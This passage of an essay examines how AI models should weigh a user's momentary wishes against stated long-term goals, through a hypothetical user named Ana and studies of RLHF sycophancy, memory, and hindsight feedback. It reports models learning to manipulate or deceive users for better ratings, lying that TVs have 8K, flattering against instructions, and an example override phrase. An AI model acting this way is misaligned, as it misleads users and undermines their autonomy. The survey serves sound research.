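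Monitoring also brings mistakes. The researchers tested Intent Assistant on recordings they had made by splicing together two unrelated tasks. About 96% of the activity it labelled a distraction really was one, and it caught about three-quarters of the distractions, but the splicing probably made them easier to spot. In the field, participants marked 50 of the 161 judgements they commented on as wrong. They may have been more likely to comment on mistakes, so this share may overstate the program's error rate. People also worried about privacy. One turned the program off when making payments, and another was unsettled that it had recognised a private chat.

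Intent Assistant helps people keep to the intention they state at the start of a session, whether that is work or rest. If someone types "resting while watching YouTube", it treats a work messenger as the distraction. Choi and colleagues consider this a way of respecting people's right to rest, and it is for someone who plans a break. But if Ana typed "watch videos" at 7 a.m. and then opened her manuscript, the program would ask whether she wanted to go back to the videos, even though she stated a different intention two weeks ago. To help with that conflict, an assistant would have to compare today's intention with the older one, and the study didn't test how people would react to that.

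### Limits set in advance

Unlike a nudge, which leaves Ana free to carry on watching, precommitment lets her restrict her later choices, and there is good evidence that people want to do this. For *Digital Addiction* (2022), Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and gave some of them an app that let them set daily limits on other apps. Changes to the limits took effect the next day. Nobody paid them to use the limits, but over 12 weeks this group spent 22 minutes less per day on social media, web browsers and YouTube, a fall of 16%. People with no self-control problems would have had little reason to set limits.

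Other participants received money for cutting down, and they still used their phones less after the payments stopped. The researchers concluded that social media use is partly a habit. Using a model of people's choices fitted to these results, they estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use.

If that average applied to Ana, self-control problems would account for about 29 of her 95 minutes. Without them, she would still watch for about 66 minutes a day, more than twice her stated limit. The average comes from other people and depends on the model's assumptions, so it can't be used to predict what Ana would do. But an ideal can be stricter than what a person would choose with perfect self-control, so an assistant shouldn't assume that every minute above the limit is a lapse.

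People also loosen the limits they set. Kovacs, Wu and Bernstein (2021), in *Not Now, Ask Later*, analysed logs from more than 8,000 users of HabitLab, which helps people spend less time online by making distracting websites harder or less pleasant to use. Users typically started with the more demanding measures and moved to easier ones over time. When HabitLab offered to save the easier setting, many chose to be asked again on their next visit. They seemed to expect to return to the harder measures soon, but they kept choosing the easy ones.

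This looks like present bias in people who don't foresee it, like the naive walker who keeps ending up at the Donut Store. But people may also have decided that the demanding measures weren't worth the trouble, and chosen "ask me later" because it was the quickest way to close a message. The logs aren't enough to tell which explanation applies to any one person. If Ana put off her 30-minute limit five mornings in a row, her assistant could bring this up in the evening and offer her a looser limit that she might keep, or no limit.

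### Who may cancel a limit

Suppose Ana asks the assistant on Sunday night to stop her videos after 30 minutes each morning and not to give in if she objects. At 7:30 on Monday the video stops, and she tells the assistant to resume it. The assistant now has two conflicting instructions from Ana, and the first already covered what to do if she objected.

OpenAI ranks instructions by authority. Fixed rules come first, then instructions from OpenAI, the developer who built the product, and the user, in that order. At the same level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. Read literally, this means the assistant should follow Monday's instruction over Sunday's. But OpenAI also tells the assistant to follow the spirit of instructions as well as their wording, and Sunday's instruction was meant to make the assistant disregard Monday's.

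A limit can be firmer if a developer sets it. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to act as a maths tutor and give hints instead of solutions. A student then tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem. OpenAI wants the model to keep giving hints, because a user can't override a developer. So if Ana signed up for an app whose developer had built in a 30-minute limit, the limit would hold. If she agreed on the same limit with a general assistant, the assistant would probably drop it the first time she objected, however much she had wanted it.

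The app in *Digital Addiction* suggests a better arrangement. Ana could change or cancel her limit whenever she liked, but the change would take effect the next day. She would keep full control over her future mornings, but changing the limit wouldn't get her any more videos that day. If she cancelled the limit on Monday and still wanted it gone on Tuesday, the assistant would have good reason to believe she had changed her mind.

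A one-day wait would be too rigid in an emergency, such as when Ana's sister sends a video message from a hospital. Letting the assistant judge what counts as an emergency would give it power over Ana that she may not have meant to give it, but if she judges, she can call anything an emergency. Since the stakes are low, I would let her override the limit immediately and have the assistant mention the override that evening. This weakens the limit, but she wouldn't have to persuade a machine to show her a message from her sister. She should also be able to choose a stricter arrangement, perhaps with a friend who can lift the limit.

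### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models

Anthropic's rules are the more explicit about conflicts between what a person asks for and what they want in the long run. Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values and behaviour, list five things that Claude should pay attention to when helping someone. Besides background preferences about how to do a task, they are:

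- **Immediate desires:** what the person is asking for, interpreted neither too literally nor too liberally. Ana wants some videos, which means neither one clip nor six hours of them.
- **Final goals:** the motives behind the request. In the document's example, Claude fixes the bug a programmer asked about and points out other bugs without necessarily fixing them.
- **Autonomy:** the person's right to decide matters within their own life. Claude can object to the way someone wants a bug fixed, but should still try to fix it that way.
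- **Wellbeing:** the person's long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, without paternalism or dishonesty.

Together, these rules seem to favour queuing the videos and perhaps mentioning the goal. Mentioning it would be like pointing out the other bugs, since Ana learns something relevant and decides what to do about it. Askell and Carlsmith also hold Claude to a higher standard for actions nobody requested. A reminder Ana asked for is therefore easier to justify than one the assistant thought of itself, so her consent matters under these rules too.

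They accept reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. They write that the situation is different if the person has said they want to improve their own abilities. Suppose Ana asks the assistant at 7 a.m. to write her next chapter. Her log would show a finished chapter, but she said she wanted to write fiction, and she wouldn't have written it. Her stated ideal gives the assistant a clear reason to offer something else, such as notes on where she left off. If she insists, the assistant should probably write the chapter under the rule about autonomy.

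The document rules out covertly steering people. It counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception, and criticises giving someone a watered-down version of what they asked for without telling them. An assistant that queued three clips and implied there were no more would break these rules. Claude may influence people with evidence, good arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion or self-interest, but not by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

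That last rule could exclude some common nudges. If the assistant opened the manuscript first because people tend to stay with whatever is on the screen, it would be relying on Ana's inertia instead of giving her a reason. The nudge would be easier to defend if she had asked for it on Sunday, because she would be using her inertia for her own purpose. A polite question like Intent Assistant's doesn't raise this problem.

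OpenAI reaches similar conclusions by different reasoning. Its models should consider how to help users achieve their long-term goals, but they must never pursue goals that the user's instructions don't state or logically imply. They may politely push back if a request goes against the user's best interests, but they should respect the user's final decision. They should refuse only when the rules require it, and the rules don't require it for cooking clips.

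OpenAI also forbids its models to pursue an agenda of their own by steering users. Reminding Ana of her goal doesn't seem to break this rule as long as she still has that goal. Once she has given it up, an assistant that keeps promoting writing is pursuing something she no longer wants, even if it got the idea from her. To follow the rule, the assistant therefore needs an accurate and current record of what she wants.

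OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the aim as balancing two things: not steering users, and understanding their goals well enough to give critical feedback. When the two conflict, the company seems to lean towards the user's choice. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that OpenAI values human autonomy and wants models to follow the order of authority even when some people might disagree with the result. An assistant that followed this would queue Ana's videos even if her writing group thought it shouldn't.

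There are exceptions for people who may be unwell. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for flights to Iceland the next day. OpenAI wants the model to suggest rest and a conversation with a professional or someone the user trusts, and not to list the flights. This is because the user seems unwell, so the example doesn't justify withholding things from people just because they act against their plans.

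These passages come from the version of 27 October 2025, which OpenAI has since updated. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe changes in December 2025 and August 2026, mainly about teenagers, unsupported premises and being clear about what a model can do. The notes mention no change to the rules on long-term goals or steering, though both updates included smaller, unlisted edits. Both companies admit that their models don't always follow these documents.

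### Advice on more important decisions

Most of the examples in these rules are small requests, such as fixing code or planning a trip. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) considers larger ones. This research note sets out the advice its author hoped an AI would give in several situations, compares it with answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and drafts rules for AI developers to adopt. It is based on a couple of days' work and describes its conclusions as very tentative.

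Their main complaint was that the models answered the question in great detail as the user had put it, when they should have asked whether it was the right question. In one scenario, a product manager at a bank feels an "itch" to do something else and asks for options. The author wanted the AI to ask more about what was behind the itch before the person concluded that they should start a company. If Ana asked for help applying to law school, an assistant following this advice would ask what had prompted the idea, and might mention that she had wanted to be a writer.

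Under the draft rules, whether the assistant should raise a new consideration depends on the stakes and on how receptive the user is likely to be. It should do so openly and keep the point separate from its answer to the question. It can mention a bias that may be affecting the user's judgement, but should present it as something anyone in their position might face. If it disagrees, it should say so and explain why, then help anyway unless the request is harmful, because the decision belongs to the user.

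Forethought also suggests that the assistant ask whether the user would thank it for questioning how they see the decision, "either now or in hindsight". Ana wouldn't thank it for mentioning the manuscript at 7 a.m., but she might by noon, which would be enough to pass this test. Under the same rules, however, the assistant shouldn't question the user's view of a decision if it expects them to find this frustrating. People who are lapsing often find reminders frustrating at the time and are grateful later, so the two rules conflict in the cases where a reminder might help most. According to the draft, high stakes and a flawed way of seeing the decision strengthen the case for speaking up. That would probably be enough to justify speaking up about the residency, but not about the videos.

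### Cases the rules leave open

A single request for videos is trivial, but 65 minutes a day above Ana's limit adds up to almost 400 hours in a year. If the assistant judges each morning separately, it will comply 365 times and never find a reason to raise the subject, but if it judges by the year, every request for a clip will look serious. None of these documents explains which period to use. One solution is for the assistant to queue the videos in the morning and show Ana the yearly figure when they review her goals together.

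"Endorse on reflection" also leaves open when the reflection should happen and who decides what it would conclude. The assistant can predict that Ana would approve of a reminder if she thought it over, but it could make the same prediction about locking her phone. It can easily check by asking her beforehand, but when it can't ask, the rule lets it rely on its own guess about what she would want on reflection, which carries less authority than an ideal she stated herself.

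Her consent and her wellbeing can also conflict. Suppose she asks the assistant to mock her whenever she misses a morning, because shame worked for her at school. She has clearly consented, the goal is hers, and she can cancel the arrangement. But she might become miserable and write no more than before. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to give weight to both autonomy and wellbeing and leave the balance to its judgement, so two versions of the model could treat her differently without either breaking a rule. An assistant might agree to try it for a week and then ask her how she felt and whether she had written more. If she had written every morning but hated it, the assistant would have to ask whether she cared more about writing or about how she felt.

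## Why training on approval favours the wish of the moment

Written rules influence how an assistant treats Ana's long-term goals, but so does training on people's ratings of its replies. People usually give these ratings within seconds, when they know whether they like a reply but not how it will turn out. If a reminder annoys Ana at 7 a.m. but she is glad of it by evening, a rating she gives right away reflects only the annoyance.

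### From a rating to a habit

The standard method of training on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two replies to the same message and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a reward model, which scores replies by predicting how much people will like them. They then train the assistant to write replies that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before. Since nobody asks the raters again later, advice that people dislike at first but come to value gets a low score, and the assistant learns to stop giving it.

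Suppose an assistant could reply to Ana's request in two ways. In both, it queues the videos, but in one it adds that she deserves a slow morning, and in the other it adds that she had planned to write. She rates each reply from 1 to 5, once immediately and once that evening.

| Reply | Rating at 7 a.m. | Rating that evening |
|---|---|---|
| "You deserve a slow morning" | 4 | 2.5 |
| "You had planned to write" | 3 | 4 |

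*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses an idealised version of the last step, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr) and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The reply's score is r, and β is how hard the developers push for high scores. Suppose the scores equal Ana's ratings and the assistant starts by giving each reply half the time. The 7 a.m. ratings put the soothing reply one point above the reminder, so training on them raises the soothing reply's share to 73% when β is 1 and to 95% when β is 3. Training on the evening ratings instead lowers its share to 18% and 1%, respectively.

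By the same formula, training makes any behaviour more common if it tends to go with high scores among the replies the model already gives. The bias comes from people's choices, and training increases it.

Shapira and colleagues checked how often real reward models have this bias. They took questions in which a user suggests a wrong answer, generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others. So approval often favours the truth when there is a right answer, but Ana's request contains no factual error for a rater to notice.

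They also conjecture that the bias is worse when the person who wrote the message rates the reply, as happens when a product learns from its thumbs-up button. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes improving a chatbot already in public use, reports several biases in such ratings. Users tended to press the button at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and often skipped it after a clarifying question. Models that predicted these ratings therefore favoured long answers over questions, and the developers decided against training the chatbot directly on the ratings. An assistant trained on such ratings might stop asking Ana whether she still wants to write.

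In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model on feedback from simulated users, some of whom wanted encouragement for habits such as drug use and rewarded the model for giving it. The model soon learned to encourage them. Even when only 2% of users gave such feedback, it learned to recognise them from details about their lives and behaved properly with everyone else. A company that checked only its model's average behaviour could easily miss this.

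There is less evidence about how real people's ratings change. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate chatbot conversations immediately and again about 44 hours later on average, usually after a related email had arrived. Across the 71 conversations rated twice, trust fell in 32 and rose in 8. Of the five measures, only trust changed by a statistically significant amount, and only just (p = 0.045). Some people lowered their ratings after checking the facts. One had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that turned out to have been repealed. The study suggests that immediate ratings can miss mistakes, but it offers little evidence that people come to value advice they disliked at first.

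### When the assistant knows more about the user

An assistant that knows Ana well could use that knowledge to help her keep to her goal, or to find the excuse she would most readily accept. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (Kelley and Riedl, 2026) tested how personal information changes a model's replies, including in conflicts like Ana's.

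They built 250 scenarios in which a user's immediate preference works against a long-term goal. In one, the user needs to stick to a budget but wants reasons to buy something now. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled in the details of each scenario, including facts the user didn't know and reasons for the assistant to support either the goal or the preference.

One copy of the model Qwen3 235B then played the assistant and another played the user, who spent ten rounds asking for reassurance and an easier way. There were three versions. In the generic one, the assistant knew nothing about the user's background. In the second, it had a short profile of the user, including age, job and personality. In the third, the user also drew on personal experience when arguing.

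The assistant gave in to the user's wish of the moment more often as the rounds went on. The profile alone made no significant difference, but the assistant gave in significantly more often when the user turned personal details into an argument.

Changing advice to suit the user isn't always a failure. If Ana explains that her sister is ill and needs her in the mornings, a good assistant should change its advice. But the simulated users only wanted to avoid effort, and the automated judge counted supporting their preference as giving in. The assistant's instructions also explained why an agreeable reply was tempting, including its benefits for user satisfaction. Instructions in real products usually aren't this explicit.

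For their other tests, Kelley and Riedl used nine models: DeepSeek V3.1, two Qwen models, two Llama models, Mistral Small 3.2, Grok 3 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. An AI judge compared replies written with and without a user profile, so a score of 50% would mean the profile made no difference.

On requests for personal advice, the judge found the personalised reply more emotionally supportive in 66% of pairs and less directive in 70%. But it found the personalised reply more accepting of the user's framing of the problem in only 27%, so the models were more willing to question the user's assumptions when they had a profile. On moral questions, a profile made the models warmer and less directive, but no more or less likely to blame the user. In debates, the personalised replies were more open to the user's position in 70% of pairs. On law and philosophy questions with known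 answers, a profile didn't generally make the models more likely to accept a wrong answer.

Kelley and Riedl attribute this pattern to the model's role. A model acting as an adviser uses personal information to diagnose the problem, which makes it more independent, while one acting as a peer uses it to get along with the user, which makes it less independent. If they are right, Ana would get better help by setting up her assistant as an adviser.

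The evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks because the tasks and measures changed along with the role. In the debates, the judge treated words such as "might" and "perhaps" as signs of openness. Similar language had also become more common in the advice replies, where it counted as tact. The paper also classes the conflicts between goals and preferences as peer conversations, even though the assistant had instructions to help a client reach a goal. A better test would keep Ana's request the same and change only the role.

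### Concessions that the assistant writes down

If Ana's assistant agrees one morning that she is "really more of an evening person", she may lose an hour of writing. If it also saves that claim to her profile, it may plan the rest of her month around it. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call this persistent sycophancy in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*.

The benchmark has 1,600 tasks, and the researchers ran it with sixteen models on two personal-agent systems, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. In each task, a user makes a questionable claim during a first chat. The researchers then delete that chat and ask three neutral questions in a new one, so the claim can carry over only if the agent wrote it down. In one example, the user insists that throwing belongings away is always wrong and recommends "Sentimental Archiving" instead. The agent records this as a preference, and when the user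 later asks for a decluttering guide for clients, the guide tells them to catalogue and keep everything.

Later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it hadn't, averaged over four measures. The second figure isn't zero because a model may produce the same view from the new questions alone. The agents chose what to save, so the difference may partly reflect which claims they were already likely to accept. The difference was still 28.4 points when the researchers compared runs of the same task.

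Saving a claim can also make it sound more certain. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it, for example by turning an opinion into a settled preference. In 25%, it left out that the claim came from the user. Saved claims also affected answers on unrelated subjects, where failures rose from 17.8% to 43.4%. A note that Ana "prefers relaxed mornings" could influence advice about which job to take.

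Newer models do much better. On Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for GPT-6-Sol. But among the newest models from four companies, the rate was still 40.8% after a claim had been saved, compared with 16.8% otherwise.

Mao and colleagues tested several corrections on one model, MiniMax-M3. These are the failure rates when the later questions were on the same subject as the claim:

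| Correction between the two chats | Hermes-Agent | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| User takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| User asks the agent to edit or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| Agent treats all its notes as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

A strong instruction not to save such claims also reduced the overall failure rate, from 35.3% to 29.3% on Hermes-Agent and from 36.5% to 29.9% on OpenClaw.

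The last correction in the table worked best but would be a poor choice for Ana. Her wish to write every morning is also an unverified note, so an assistant that discounted everything it had saved would discount her ideal along with her excuses. Mao and colleagues say that future tests should measure how much useful personalisation survives. For Ana, a more precise note would probably be better, such as "At 7 a.m. on the fifteenth day, Ana said she would rather rest." This records what she said that morning without turning it into a lasting preference.

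### Rating advice after its consequences

Better notes would limit the damage from a concession, but the assistant would still have a reason to make one. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove that reason by collecting feedback later. After a user receives advice and acts on it, a language model simulates what happens next, and someone rates the advice only after the simulation.

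The main example in one paper on hindsight feedback is a shopping assistant. A customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and none of the three on offer has it. An assistant trained on immediate ratings learned to say that two of them did, because this pleased the customer. With hindsight feedback, the rater finds out that the television lacks 8K before giving a score, so lying no longer raises the score.

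The simulation can be inaccurate and still remove the incentive to lie, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on what the assistant told the customer. For example, the assistant can't raise a television's resolution by describing it more enthusiastically.

Liang and colleagues trained two versions of a small model using an AI judge in place of human raters, then tested them with 200 people. Each person received a requirement, talked to one of the models as a shopping assistant, and decided whether to buy. They rated the service before and after finding out whether their purchase met the requirement.

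| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the two assistants were equally good, even though the first assistant left people worse off than if they had bought nothing.

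This is strong evidence against training a shopping assistant on immediate ratings, but Ana's case is harder. A television either has 8K resolution or it doesn't, and the researchers had told people what they needed. To simulate Ana's evening, a model would have to predict how she would feel after writing or watching, and whether she would still care about the novel. That would require the same assumptions about her biases and goals as any other method of inferring what she wants. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough when consequences unfold in stages over a long time.

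### An opt-in mode for long-term wellbeing

In *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, Ashton Anderson and three colleagues ask AI companies to offer at least one widely available mode that aims at people's long-term wellbeing. Users would opt in, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising.

The user would also choose a role for the assistant. A concierge carries out requests, a collaborator thinks a problem through with the user, and a coach challenges them when it matters. If the coach objected, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it or change its role. Companies would have to state the aim of each role and test it again after major updates.

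Such a mode is difficult to train because if Ana finishes a story in June, it is hard to tell which of a hundred morning replies helped. Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, each needing more resources than the last. The first is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as supporting someone without endorsing everything they say. The second is to train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third is to follow people for days or weeks and favour whole conversations that left them with less regret or a clearer view of their situation. Nobody has yet tested the complete proposal, so there are no results to compare with the hindsight experiment.

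Such a mode might need intrusive follow-up, and wellbeing is hard to measure. Anderson and colleagues reply that follow-up should be voluntary and collect as little as possible. They add that companies already train on measures such as engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results. They also argue that changing the product design would not be enough, because a coach built on a model trained to please would keep reverting to pleasing the user.

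Any measure of wellbeing also depends on a view of what makes a life good. Anderson and colleagues mention two established questionnaires. On the Satisfaction with Life Scale, people judge their lives as a whole, while the PERMA Profiler has separate questions about areas such as relationships, meaning and accomplishment. If Ana wrote alone every morning, she might score higher on accomplishment and lower on relationships. Someone would then have to decide how much each should count, and she might disagree with that decision.

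They reply that their proposal doesn't depend on any one philosophical doctrine, and that choice, openness and the right to overrule the assistant protect people from having values imposed on them. They accept that this protection is incomplete, because default settings, labels and design can still steer users. Measuring Ana's progress towards goals she set herself would avoid some of the problem. But it would reward an assistant for holding her to a goal that was making her miserable, so she would have to be able to revise the goal.

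Ana might choose the coach on Sunday, then override that choice by switching to the concierge at 7 a.m. on Monday. She should be able to do this, but if the company counted every switch as a failure by the coach and trained it to prevent switching, the coach would again be learning from her wish of the moment.

### Later approval can be shaped too

Waiting until evening to ask Ana what she thought of the advice gives the assistant all day to influence her answer. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant aims to maximise her future satisfaction, so it soothes her worries about her health because this works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling truly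 satisfied, though this would have horrified her at the start.

An assistant could do the same to Ana by persuading her that wanting to write a novel had been vanity. She would then approve of the soothing reply in both the evening and the morning, so delayed ratings would not reveal the problem.

Williams and colleagues observed something similar in another simulation, in which users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who tried it had a good experience at first and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, which made users more likely to try it. The researchers admit that this setup is unrealistic, but it shows how training on a later rating can teach a model to change what people do to improve that rating.

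Hindsight simulation only partly protects against this. It can stop an assistant from benefiting when it raises false hopes about a product, because the simulated outcome doesn't depend on the assistant's sales talk. But Liang and colleagues assume in their mathematics that the user's underlying preferences are fixed, and the rater considers both the earlier conversation and the outcome. If the assistant changed what the customer wanted from a television, a good rating might reflect that change.

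Going back to the person's original preferences also has drawbacks. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit about a man whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, but who will hate the life if his assistant motivates him to become one. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would keep encouraging him anyway. Ana could end up in the same position if her picture of writing is too romantic.

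Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide which preferences an AI should satisfy when those preferences can change. All eight either can allow influence the person wouldn't want or make the AI too cautious to be much use. One of the two they propose allows influence only if every version of the person would consider the result at least as good as if the AI had done nothing. That would rule out talking Ana out of her novel, but also the reminder if, at 7 a.m., she would rather not have it. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count.

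## How an assistant can replace the user's ideal with its own

An assistant could turn down all of Ana's requests for videos and still fail her. Suppose it helps her with her goal for six months and keeps tidying up the wording. "Write fiction every morning" becomes "write regularly", then "build a sustainable creative routine", and finally a plan with eight hours of sleep, a daily walk and a personal essay every Sunday. Ana approves each revision after a glance. By the end she is rested and productive and no longer thinks about fiction, but she never decided to give it up.

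The assistant has substituted its own picture of a good life for Ana's without her informed agreement. This is harder to spot than giving in to her morning wishes, because by most measures she is doing well. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines being in control as the ability to set goals and achieve them reliably. By that definition, Ana has lost some control even if she now meets every goal on her list, because she no longer sets them.

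### Berlin's warning about the higher self

The worry about people who claim to speak for someone else's higher self comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* (1958). Berlin starts with the attractive idea that being free means being one's own master. People notice that their impulses sometimes master them, so they divide themselves into a "real" self that reasons and plans and a lower self that gives in. Ana does this when she says the real her is the writer, not the person watching videos.

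As Berlin puts it, anyone who claims to know what a person's real self wants can then "ignore the actual wishes of men or societies". He was thinking of states, parties and churches.

Berlin accepts that it is sometimes justifiable to force people towards something they would pursue if they were more enlightened, such as public health. He objects to the further claim that they aren't being forced because their real selves have already agreed to it. He calls this a "monstrous impersonation", since it treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. An assistant that locked Ana's video app could admit that it was overriding her, and she could object. If it told her that the real Ana had asked for the lock, it would be treating her objection as if it came from someone other than the real Ana.

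An assistant has far less power than a state, and Ana can switch hers off. But Berlin also considers a way to control people without force. If freedom only meant that nothing stopped people from doing what they wished, a tyrant could free his subjects by conditioning them to lose the wishes he found inconvenient. Berlin thinks this shows that the definition is wrong. An assistant that talks to Ana every day has many chances to persuade her, and it could change what she wants without anyone at the company intending it.

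### Filling the gaps in a vague ideal

On that first evening, Ana didn't say what kind of fiction she wanted to write, whether she hoped to publish it, or what she would give up for it. An assistant that plans her mornings needs answers to these questions, and if it doesn't ask her, it takes them from its training.

Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, in *The Intercepted Self*, argue that the output of generative AI tends towards an average that rarely reflects the person who asked for it. If Ana asks for help with becoming a writer, she might get daily word counts, a newsletter and a list of literary agents, because many people who write about writing online want those things, even if she only wants to write stories for her sister. Schiller and colleagues also worry that assistants will anticipate people's initiatives as well as carry out their tasks. If an assistant gives Ana a plan before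 she has thought about what she wants, she may never find out what she would have come up with herself. Their argument is conceptual, and they treat the effect on the self as an open question.

The developer's values also fill gaps in the user's stated ideal. In *The Moral Education of an Alien Mind* (2026), Rozenshtein, a law professor who now works at Anthropic, describes the company's constitution for Claude as aggressively "WEIRD" (Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic). The constitution emphasises privacy, self-determination and individual wellbeing, whereas many ethical traditions put family, community or harmony first.

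Suppose Ana's grandmother expects her for breakfast every day. An assistant that starts from self-determination might treat the breakfasts as an obstacle to her writing, while one that starts from family duty might treat the writing as an indulgence to fit in afterwards. Ana has said nothing that favours either view. Under the constitution, Claude should be reticent about contested political and social questions, but a morning routine doesn't look like one, so Claude might take sides without recognising it.

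As Rozenshtein notes, Anthropic admits that its framework isn't fully neutral. The constitution's best reply is its rule on wellbeing, which tells Claude not to impose its own notion of what is good for people and suggests drawing instead on humanity's accumulated wisdom about how to be a good presence in someone's life. By that standard, flattery and encouraging isolation are harmful, while honesty, genuine connection and support for personal growth are signs of care.

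This is a reasonable default for a user who has said very little, but it still assumes a particular picture of a good life. It would fit badly if Ana dreamed of spending a year alone in a cabin with her manuscript. A rule against imposing an ideal works best when she has already said what she wants, because the assistant can then check its plan against her words.

Asking Ana would help, but the choice of questions also reflects values. In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, Lang doubts that any AI advisor could be completely open about values, because something has to determine which questions it asks. For example, "What would you need to give up to write every day?" and "How would your family feel about this?" could lead Ana to different plans.

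A model may also fail to follow a rule like "don't impose your own notion of the good". *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2026) compared the instructions given to an AI career coach with everything it said in two studies, which together had 17,930 turns by the coach and its users. The coach, which ran on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, kept to rules that are easy to check, such as a limit on reply length. Its instructions also told it not to flatter users and to challenge them gently, but it praised them in half of its turns and almost never challenged them. A newer model might do better, but the rule against imposing its own notion of the good is also about manner, and a reply that breaks such a rule looks much like one that follows it.

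### Mistaking one's own values for the person's true self

Even when a person has described both sides of a conflict, an observer has to decide which side is really them. In the first experiment of *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014), by George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe, participants read about people whose behaviour had changed. Participants were more likely to say that the new behaviour came from the person's true self when the change was for the better than when it was for the worse.

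"Better" depends on who is judging, so the second experiment used changes that American liberals and conservatives evaluate differently. Each group tended to see the true self emerging when they approved of the change.

One explanation is that liberals and conservatives have different theories about whether the true self lies in feelings or in considered beliefs. The third experiment tested this with descriptions of a man called Mark. In one version, Mark is an evangelical Christian who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. Liberals were more inclined than conservatives to say that the attraction was part of his true self. In the other version, Mark believes that same-sex relationships are perfectly acceptable but has negative feelings about them. This time, liberals were more inclined to say that his belief was part of his true self. People's answers followed their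 own values, whether those values matched Mark's feelings or his beliefs.

The experiments used short stories about strangers, and they can't show that anyone was wrong about Mark, because there is no independent measure of his true self. They do show how easily observers can mistake their own approval for insight into someone's character. The philosophy discussed earlier makes this mistake easier, because it can support either side. Given the same log, an assistant that favoured fiction could follow Watson and say that Ana's calm judgement expresses her values, while one that favoured rest could follow Arpaly and say that her conduct was wiser than her principles. Both would seem to be reading her character.

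Language models learn from text by people who judge one another in this way, so they may well have picked up the same bias. Researchers could test for it by giving a model both versions of Mark's story many times. A biased model would choose his convictions in one version and his feelings in the other, depending on which it agreed with, while a consistent model would choose the same one in both. The same test would work with Ana if researchers kept her conflict the same and changed only her goal, for example from writing fiction to gambling more boldly.

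### Changing the person until the description fits

A mistaken description of Ana may become true if she acts on it. Lang calls this the interference problem, in which an AI advisor that tries to describe a person's values may end up determining them. People tend to give machines more authority than they deserve, and Ana may think that an assistant with months of records knows her better than she does. If it tells her that she is really an essayist, she might believe it, start writing essays and get better at them. Six months later, her log would support what the assistant had told her, and anyone checking its accuracy would count this as a correct prediction.

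Lang expects the risk to depend on how often people consult the advisor, how much they trust it, whether it sticks to facts or exploits their biases, and how impressionable or isolated they are. He recommends a cautious style by default, which users could change. He also points out that advertisers, friends and relatives already influence us, often without our consent. In his view, many personal advisors should be less dangerous than one central system that nudges everybody.

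That last argument is weaker if the advisors run on the same few models. Ten million assistants could each know a different user and still fill the gaps in those users' ideals in the same way. Friends and relatives at least differ from one another, and Ana usually knows what they want. She can discount her mother's views on fiction because she knows her mother wants a lawyer in the family.

#### The mathematics of influence

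The usual model of an AI that pursues human preferences scores every outcome with one fixed function. Carroll and colleagues propose a formal model in which the score also depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and which the AI's actions can change. In their model, a system influences someone if that person's state develops differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. The system has an incentive to influence them if every plan that is best by its own objective involves doing so.

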